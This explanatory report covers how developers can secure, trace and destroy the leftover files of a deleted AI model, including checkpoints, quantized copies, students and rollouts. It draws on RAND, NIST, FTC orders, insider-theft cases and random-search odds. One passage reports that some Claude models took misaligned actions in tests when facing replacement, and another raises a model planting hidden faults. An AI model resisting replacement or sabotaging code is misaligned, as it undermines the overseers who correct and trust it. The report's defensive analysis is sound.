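RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies, and described five levels of security for model weights. Even the second-lowest level calls for keeping all copies on a limited number of monitored, access-controlled systems. Many other protections depend on this step, because a company can't watch or restrict copies it has lost track of. RAND warns that thorough security elsewhere doesn't help if a less secure copy exists.

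RAND considers insiders one of the biggest remaining risks at the second level, which is not designed to stop them. The third level is meant to, by cutting the number of people with authorized access to the weights and making the rest work through software that is hard to copy from. Some of the experts said that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, but others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

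This advice works better for the final weights than for most leftovers. According to RAND, most uses of a model don't require free access to the complete weights, so a company can put them behind a restrictive interface. Research on earlier versions is harder to restrict this way, because a training program has to read the whole checkpoint to resume a run, and researchers who want to modify a model often work with its files directly.

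Leftovers also tend to belong to different teams. The team that serves the model looks after the final weights, but a product team may own a fine-tuned version and a data team may own the rollouts. People who handle rollouts probably think of them as data rather than as part of a model, so they may apply the rules for data, which in many companies allow wide access so that researchers can reuse it. No public survey seems to compare how companies guard these files, so this is a judgment based on incentives and habits.

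Smaller files are also harder to protect. RAND assumes that frontier models take up terabytes, which makes unauthorized copying easier to monitor or prevent, and its fourth security level includes hardware that limits how fast data can leave the system. If that limit were 10 GB per day, copying out the 16-bit weights would take 200 days, the 4-bit copy 50 days, the student six days, and the saved outputs four days. A limit chosen to protect the weights would therefore do little to protect the smaller files. RAND's experts also disagreed about whether such limits can work without severely hampering legitimate use.

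A company may also decide how strongly to protect a leftover by testing what it can do today, but it would be safer to rate a base model by what somebody could turn it into using the other leftovers. RAND leaves out models whose weights nobody considers critical to secure, and suggests that protections could vary with each model's assessed risk. A base model would do worse than the final model on many tests of dangerous abilities, so the company might protect it less. But in the trillion-weight example, $10,000 of training on saved outputs could recover much of the difference.

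Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalization their central principle for protecting algorithmic insights. A company limits where a complete insight exists and separates the groups who know different parts of it. Developers could treat files the same way. If different people control the base model and the rollouts, one person's access is much less useful. But researchers who need both would have to ask for them, and the stricter levels in that report already substantially restrict ordinary research.

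Frontier companies have also made public security commitments. RAND cites Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from 2023, as documents that match a model's capabilities and risks with requirements the company promises to meet. It is unclear whether the current versions of such commitments cover checkpoints, students and fine-tuned versions. All three contain weights, so a promise to protect "model weights" might apply to all of them, or only to the finished model that the company named. Saved outputs contain no weights, so even a generous reading of that promise would not cover them.

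Files that a public document doesn't mention may still be protected, because companies also have internal security rules, and RAND accepts that companies can't responsibly publish everything. A clear commitment would list the kinds of files it covers. It would also specify whether a student or fine-tuned version automatically gets the same protection as the model it came from, and who can decide otherwise.

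RAND's recommendations are also limited to protecting weights. RAND considers the confidentiality of architecture, training data and source code important but treats these as separate problems. A company could follow all of the 2024 advice and still leave its rollouts, graders and training records open to most of its staff.

### How the ranking fits known cases

The best-documented insider case is that of Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding stole more than 2,000 pages of confidential information between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, the networking hardware that connects them, and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The announcement doesn't mention model weights, checkpoints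 or training data.

While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China called Zhisuan, which proposed to train large AI models, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. The files he took wouldn't restore any particular model, but they could help someone with money and chips build a working cluster, where they could then use a base model or rollouts. Ding's choice of files fits the idea that a departing employee with plans for a cluster values know-how, but it is weak evidence of what he would have preferred, because employees can only take what their jobs give them access to.

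Ding's defense argued at trial that the documents didn't meet the legal definition of a trade secret, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). In January 2026, after three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted him on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

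Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood, although Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his ruling, as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

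On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus a day in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, plus a fine reported as $2,500 in Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, and as $25,000 in Business Today. Ding is appealing, and in October the US State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The Justice Department's announcement doesn't describe any system that Zhisuan built with the documents, so the case doesn't show how much they were worth to a competitor.

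The second case is still before the courts. In October 2026, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged the engineer with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), OpenAI said it had no indication at that time that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The complaint doesn't describe what the engineer might have wanted to do with any recordings.

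The engineer pleaded not guilty to the single charge in November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal. He left custody on bond later that month, according to Combs's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). No court has decided whether the allegations are true.

If the allegations are true, the target was know-how. The Justice Department says people regularly used the room to discuss proprietary research, product plans, dealings with governments and commercial relationships (Kanchwala, 2026, *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*). Recordings of such talks wouldn't help an outsider run a deleted model, but a rival might learn from them which methods worked or which projects to copy.

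By 2024, RAND had counted one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites news reports about Mistral and Meta. A customer's employee leaked the Mistral file, a quantized copy that had already left the developer's own systems. Quantized copies are the kind of leftover that an outsider with little compute can use most easily.

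These few cases are consistent with the ranking, but they can't test most of it. None involves rollouts or graders, which rank high for a rival with a cluster. A company would probably notice the theft of a rollout archive later than the theft of its final weights, if it noticed at all, and it might have no reason to announce the theft. The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that nobody has taken such files.

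## Can the leftovers be found and destroyed?

A developer can erase only the files it knows about. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), the US government's general guidance on erasing data, assumes that an organization already knows where its sensitive information is. It warns that an organization without this knowledge will probably lose control of some of the drives that hold the information. The problem is severe for a frontier model, because training and serving put copies on so many machines.

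### Tracing copies and descendants

A search starts with a storage inventory, which lists every system that can hold files and the large files on each. It has to cover shared storage, the local drives of individual machines, backups, cloud accounts and partners' data centers. Reading all of this is slow but feasible. The storage system behind Solar Open held 963 TB after 55 days of training, and a program reading 10 GB per second could read it all in about 27 hours.

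The program also needs a way to recognize the model, usually a cryptographic hash, which is a short number computed from every bit of a file. Identical files have the same hash whatever their names, and different files practically never do. A company can keep the model's hash after the deletion and compare it with the hash of every file it finds.

But changing a single bit of a single weight produces a completely different hash, so a quantized or fine-tuned copy doesn't match. Converting an exact copy to another file format or splitting it into a different number of files also prevents a match. Hashing each weight matrix separately solves these last two problems, as long as the weights stay the same. It doesn't help with quantization, which changes nearly all of them.

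Comparing the weights approximately works better. The fingerprint that Chen and colleagues proposed, for example, records only the norm, or overall size, of each matrix. Suppose that rounding adds errors $E$ to a matrix $W$, that the errors are unrelated to the weights, and that they are typically a tenth as large. Then

$$\lVert W+E\rVert \approx \sqrt{\lVert W\rVert^2 + \lVert E\rVert^2} = \lVert W\rVert\sqrt{1+0.01} \approx 1.005\,\lVert W\rVert.$$

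The norm changes by only half a percent, so a search that tolerates small differences should still find the copy. The table lists what each method should find, based on how it works.

| Leftover | Hash of the whole file | Hash of each matrix | Approximate comparison of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy under a new name | Found | Found | Found |
| Same weights in another file format | Missed | Found, if the numbers are unchanged | Found |
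| Quantized copy | Missed | Missed | Usually found |
| Fine-tuned version | Missed | Missed, except for unchanged matrices | Usually found |
| Adapter without its model | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Student | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Saved outputs | Missed | Missed | Missed |

None of these methods can reveal what is in an encrypted archive without its key. To find archives, adapters, student models and saved outputs, a company needs records of how each was made.

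A lineage record lists which files went into making each new file. Suppose one team rounds the deleted model's final weights to 4 bits, another fine-tunes the rounded copy, and a third saves the fine-tuned version's answers and trains a student model on them. If every step is on record, an investigator can follow the chain from the final weights to the student. If only the rounding is missing, the investigator cannot use the record to connect the later files to the deleted model, even though the other teams recorded their work.

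In a large project, even careful record-keeping is likely to miss some files. If people made 500 files from a model and the company had a 99% chance of recording each one, an average of five would be missing from the record. The chance of a complete record would be $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. Records are more reliable if the training and storage software writes them automatically, because engineers in a hurry may forget to write them.

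Access logs can fill some of the gaps. They show which accounts and programs read a file and when, so an investigator can check what a program wrote after it read the full weights. But inference servers read the full weights every time they start, so unusual entries are hard to find among thousands of ordinary ones. Companies also discard old logs. If they keep them for 90 days, a copy that somebody made four months ago won't appear.

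### Erasing the drives

The July 2025 draft of the NIST guidelines describes three levels of erasure. Clearing a drive protects its data from someone reading it with ordinary software. Purging should protect the data even from an advanced laboratory, and may leave the drive reusable. Destroying should give the same protection but makes the drive unusable. The final version followed in September. According to NIST's announcement, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), the final version leaves most technical details to other standards and adds guidance on cryptographic erasure.

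The simplest way to clear a drive is to overwrite it with other data. On a magnetic hard disk, this typically hinders recovery even in a laboratory. Some organizations used to overwrite disks as many as 39 times, but Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against repeated passes because the extra passes add very little protection. They recommend purging or destroying the disk instead.

Overwriting is much less reliable on solid-state drives, which most AI clusters use for fast storage. Their memory cells wear out after many writes, so the drive spreads the wear by sending new data to fresh cells, even when a program tries to overwrite an existing file. The old data can remain in the original cells. These drives also have spare memory that the computer can't address. In the draft's example, a drive has 1,024 GB of memory but only 900 GB is available to the user, so a program could overwrite all 900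 GB and leave old data in the other 124 GB.

That is enough space for about a quarter of a model with a trillion weights stored at 4 bits each, and drives that cached the same model could retain different parts of it. Recovering and combining those parts would take specialist equipment and a lot of luck, so for most models this risk is probably much smaller than the risk from a forgotten backup.

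Many drives have a built-in sanitize command that also reaches the spare memory, but the user has to trust that the manufacturer implemented it correctly. Degaussing, which erases magnetic disks with a strong magnetic field, doesn't work on flash memory, and older degaussers may be too weak for newer disks.

Physical destruction can fail too. Bending a drive or shooting a hole through it may leave parts that a laboratory can read. Because drives now pack data densely, Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend shredding and pulverizing only for the least sensitive data. For more sensitive data, the remaining options are melting, burning or completely disintegrating the drive. All of these methods are awkward in a data center, where one drive may hold pieces of many projects' files. Erasing only the model's share is possible, but it is hard to confirm that none of it ended up in other areas, so the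 preferred method in the guidelines is to erase the whole drive.

### Erasing the key instead

Cryptographic erasure avoids most of these problems if the company encrypted the weights from the start. Encryption turns the weights $W$ into unreadable data $C$ using a key $k$, and only the same key turns them back:

$$C = E_k(W), \qquad W = D_k(C).$$

A typical key is 256 bits, or 32 bytes. Destroying every copy of it makes a 2 TB encrypted weight file unreadable, usually within a fraction of a second. Every backup of the encrypted file becomes unreadable too, including forgotten ones. There are about $10^{77}$ possible keys, so a computer that tried $10^{18}$ per second would need more than $10^{51}$ years to try half.

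The cipher also has to remain secure, because somebody who kept the encrypted file could read it if researchers later found a serious weakness. For a very dangerous model, a company might therefore destroy the key and then erase the encrypted data. The guidelines allow cryptographic erasure as a supplement to other methods.

Chandramouli and Hibbard warn against relying on cryptographic erasure if anyone stored sensitive data on the drive before turning on encryption, or if nobody knows whether that happened. Old blocks may still hold the unencrypted data, and destroying the key does not affect it. Surviving copies of the key are just as serious a problem. Companies back up keys to guard against accidental loss, and some encryption software stores keys in ordinary files that a backup system may copy. According to a summary by BitRaser, a company that sells erasure software, the final guidelines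 keep these conditions and require encryption of at least 128-bit strength.

Many systems encrypt data with one key, then encrypt that key with a second, called a wrapping key. Destroying the wrapping key makes the data unreadable if no readable copy of the first key exists. This suits a model with many leftovers, because a company could give each file its own key and encrypt all of those keys with one wrapping key. It could then erase the checkpoints, backups and rollouts together by destroying the wrapping key.

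Cryptographic erasure works well on forgotten backups that are still encrypted with the destroyed key, but it doesn't reach copies that somebody made after decrypting the model. An inference server has to decrypt the weights to use them, and if it also caches them unencrypted on a local drive, that copy survives the loss of the key. So does a quantized copy that another team encrypted with its own key.

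### How long cloud providers take

A company that stores files in the cloud can't overwrite or burn the drives itself. Chandramouli and Hibbard note that cryptographic erasure may be its only practical way to purge the files. Otherwise it has to wait for the provider to delete them, and as of 2025 the deletion periods in the three largest providers' documentation and terms differed considerably.

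| Provider | Live data | Backups and final deletion | Waiting period before a key is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Access to a deleted object in S3 normally ends within seconds | No general period stated; customers decide how long their own backups last | 7 to 30 days |
| Google | Typically deleted within about two months | Backups expire within about six months of the request | 30 days by default |
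| Microsoft | Kept for 90 days after a subscription ends | Deleted within another 90 days | 7 to 90 days |

The periods are not directly comparable, since Amazon's covers a single file and Microsoft's covers a closed account. An authorized person can cancel a key's deletion during its waiting period, which protects customers from mistakes. Even with this wait, destroying a key in Google's cloud could make a model's backups unreadable months before they expire.

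Customers can also choose settings that delay a deletion. If a storage account keeps old versions of files, an ordinary delete command may only hide the newest one. Amazon offers a lock that prevents anyone, including the account's owner, from deleting a file before a set date. Companies use it to protect files from ransomware and administrators' mistakes, but it would also preserve a locked backup of a checkpoint until that date, even if the company decided to delete the model.

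### How far down the chain should a deletion reach?

Somebody also has to decide which descendants to delete. The closest legal precedents are the model-deletion orders of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces these orders to the FTC's 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, which had harvested data from Facebook users. The company had to delete all work product, "including any algorithms or equations, that originated, in whole or in part, from" the data.

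Later definitions vary. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with the photo app company Everalbum covers "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" its users' biometric information. An order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid also covers derived data. The camera maker Ring had to delete affected models "unless such deletion is technically infeasible". Amazon, which had kept recordings of children's voices, didn't have to delete any existing models but had to stop using deleted recordings to build or improve models.

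The differences in wording could greatly affect which leftovers of a language model an order covers. A fine-tuned version contains the original's weights, so any of these definitions would probably cover it. A student learned only from the original's outputs, so a lawyer could dispute whether its makers developed it "using" the unlawful data, though it arguably "originated in part" from that data. Saved outputs are neither models nor algorithms, so the Everalbum definition would probably exclude them, while the Rite Aid wording might cover them. Courts have provided little help, since the FTC obtained these orders almost entirely through settlements. Wilf-Townsend found no court ruling on the remedy as of 2025.

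The orders also have a different purpose from a deletion for safety. The FTC wants to take away what a company gained from unlawful data and stop any continuing harm, so it targets what the company made with that data. The company could lawfully keep a checkpoint from before it added the data. If the aim is to make a dangerous capability unavailable, that checkpoint may be one of the first things to delete, because somebody could finish training it.

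Wilf-Townsend supports deletion in some cases. If a company has to delete only the data, it can keep most of what it gained, and its models can keep revealing or inferring private information. Fines can also deter, but they are hard to set correctly, and a company that has paid one may keep using the model. His main objection is that the current wording amounts to a "no bad bytes" rule, under which any amount of unlawful data requires deleting the whole model. Shakespeare's complete works are about 1.18 million tokens, or 0.000009% of the 13 trillion that OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4. If training on them had been unlawful, the rule would require deleting GPT-4, although very little of its value comes from Shakespeare.

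A safety deletion could go too far in the same way. Later models often train on text from earlier ones, so a rule that required deleting every model with any trace of the deleted one could eliminate a company's whole product line and many of its competitors' models.

But the share of training data is a poor measure of what a descendant inherited. DeepSeek's saved texts were tiny compared with the pre-training data of R1's base model, yet training on them restored nearly all of the reasoning ability that reinforcement learning had added. A better measure would be how much of the dangerous capability a leftover would restore, alone or combined with other surviving material. By that measure, complete copies, late checkpoints and most fine-tuned versions should be destroyed, and usually rollouts too if a base model survives. A successor that trained on a little of the deleted model's text could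 be kept if tests show that it lacks the capability.

Wilf-Townsend proposes that courts consider how culpable the company was, how the hardships compare, and whether a narrower remedy would work. The last two also apply well to safety. Culpability matters less, because a careful company can accidentally train a model that is as dangerous as a reckless company's.

The FTC may be moving away from this remedy. In March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said that deletions of data and algorithms are seen as "the more extreme measures", though he added that all options remained available, according to Hughes and Whitford's *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (2026). The commission's settlement with the dating site OkCupid the same day required no deletion, although OkCupid had given users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014. Clarifai deleted 3 million photos anyway,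 along with the facial-recognition models it had trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026).

### Reasons to keep something

The law sometimes forbids deletion. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erases within 30 days. Business customers on certain plans were exempt. OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended in late September, but it still had to keep those it had already saved.

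Logs of that kind can be used to train a student model. If OpenAI had decided to delete a model that summer, it would have had to keep many of the model's outputs, even if its safety team wanted to destroy them. The Times had also asked the court to order the destruction of GPT models trained on its articles. A plaintiff can reasonably want the logs kept as evidence and the models destroyed as the alleged product of infringement, so it may seek to destroy one leftover in the same lawsuit that preserves another.

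The FTC order against Everalbum addressed this conflict by letting the company keep material that a law or court required it to keep, but the company had to describe the material and name the legal duty in a sworn statement. Within 30 days after the duty ended, it had to swear that it had deleted the material. A developer could use the same procedure for a voluntary deletion, which would at least prevent a temporary exception from becoming permanent through neglect.

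Companies also promise to keep models. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models with significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It reasoned that some users value particular older models and that researchers can learn from them. In tests, some Claude models had also taken misaligned actions when they faced replacement, and Anthropic hoped that preservation would make retirement less threatening to them. It also thought models might have morally relevant preferences.

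Anthropic can't delete every copy of a released model without breaking this promise, which doesn't cover models it trained but never put to significant use. The copies it keeps will remain a target for thieves, but the company can reduce the risk by keeping only a few, encrypted and offline, where almost nobody needs access. Deleting every copy would also protect against the company's future leaders, which no storage arrangement controlled by those leaders can do.

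Incident investigators have a stronger reason than most people to have access to a dangerous model. Logs record what the model did, but investigators may need to run it to learn why it did it and what it would do under slightly different conditions. If the model wrote code or training data that the company still uses, they may also want to test whether it would plant a hidden fault. Deleting the weights too early could destroy the best evidence about harm that has already spread. Safety researchers could also use the model to check whether a new test would have caught its behavior. But giving more teams access increases the risk of a leak, and an investigation without a deadline can delay deletion indefinitely.

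Companies also have a commercial reason to keep a model. At a common cloud price of 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month, storing a 2 TB model costs about $46 a month, while retraining the trillion-weight model from the earlier example would cost $14.6 million. A company that thinks it might resume work will nearly always find storage cheaper, unless it counts the cost of guarding the model and the harm from a theft.

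Splitting the key offers a compromise. A company can encrypt the weights and divide the key into two shares, $a$ and $b$, such that

$$k = a \oplus b,$$

where $\oplus$ compares the shares bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. If $a$ is random, neither share reveals anything about the key. The company could hold one share and an outside body the other, so that investigators could open the model only if both agreed. Either side could later complete the deletion by destroying its own share. This does not bind the company if it secretly kept the full key or another copy of the weights.

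### What could an inspector establish?

An inspector can verify the destruction of a particular item quite well. The inspector can check a drive's serial number against the inventory, watch the drive burn and sign a certificate. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend a certificate for each drive that records the method, the tool, the date and the person who checked the result. An inspector who holds a share of the key to an encrypted file can destroy that share and doesn't have to take the company's word for that step.

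The FTC's orders rely much more on the company's word. Everalbum had 90 days to delete its affected models and confirm this in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The deletion clause doesn't specify how to erase them. The commission can demand records and interview employees, and the order lasts 20 years, so a false statement carries a legal risk for a long time. Clarifai also certified its deletion to the commission on April 7, 2026, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. Even an honest statement can be wrong, because the person who signs it may not know about a copy.

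An inspector could look for unlisted copies by searching drives at random. If $k$ of a company's drives hold a copy and the inspector searches a fraction $f$ of all its drives, the chance of missing every copy is roughly

$$(1-f)^k.$$

An inspector who searched a random tenth of the drives would miss all of 50 scattered copies only about 0.5% of the time, but would miss a single copy 90% of the time. To have a 99% chance of finding a single copy, the inspector would have to search 99% of the drives. Random searches are therefore good at exposing a careless deletion, which leaves many copies behind, but poor at finding one copy that somebody hid. These odds hold only if the search method can detect the copy and the company presented all of its drives.

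An unlisted copy is much less likely if automatic lineage records began before training, purchase records account for every drive, and access logs show no unexplained transfers. But the inspector has to trust these records, and the company usually controls them. Chandramouli and Hibbard point out that if an organization loses track of ordinary drives at any stage before erasure, its erasure records show only that it erased specific drives, not all the drives it should have.

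An inspector could therefore certify that the developer destroyed every item on a list, and that a search of certain systems with certain methods found nothing else. To certify that no copy exists anywhere, the inspector would have to search every place a copy could be, including drives that belong to customers, partners and former employees. One of those drives could hold the complete weights even if the developer's data centers passed every check.
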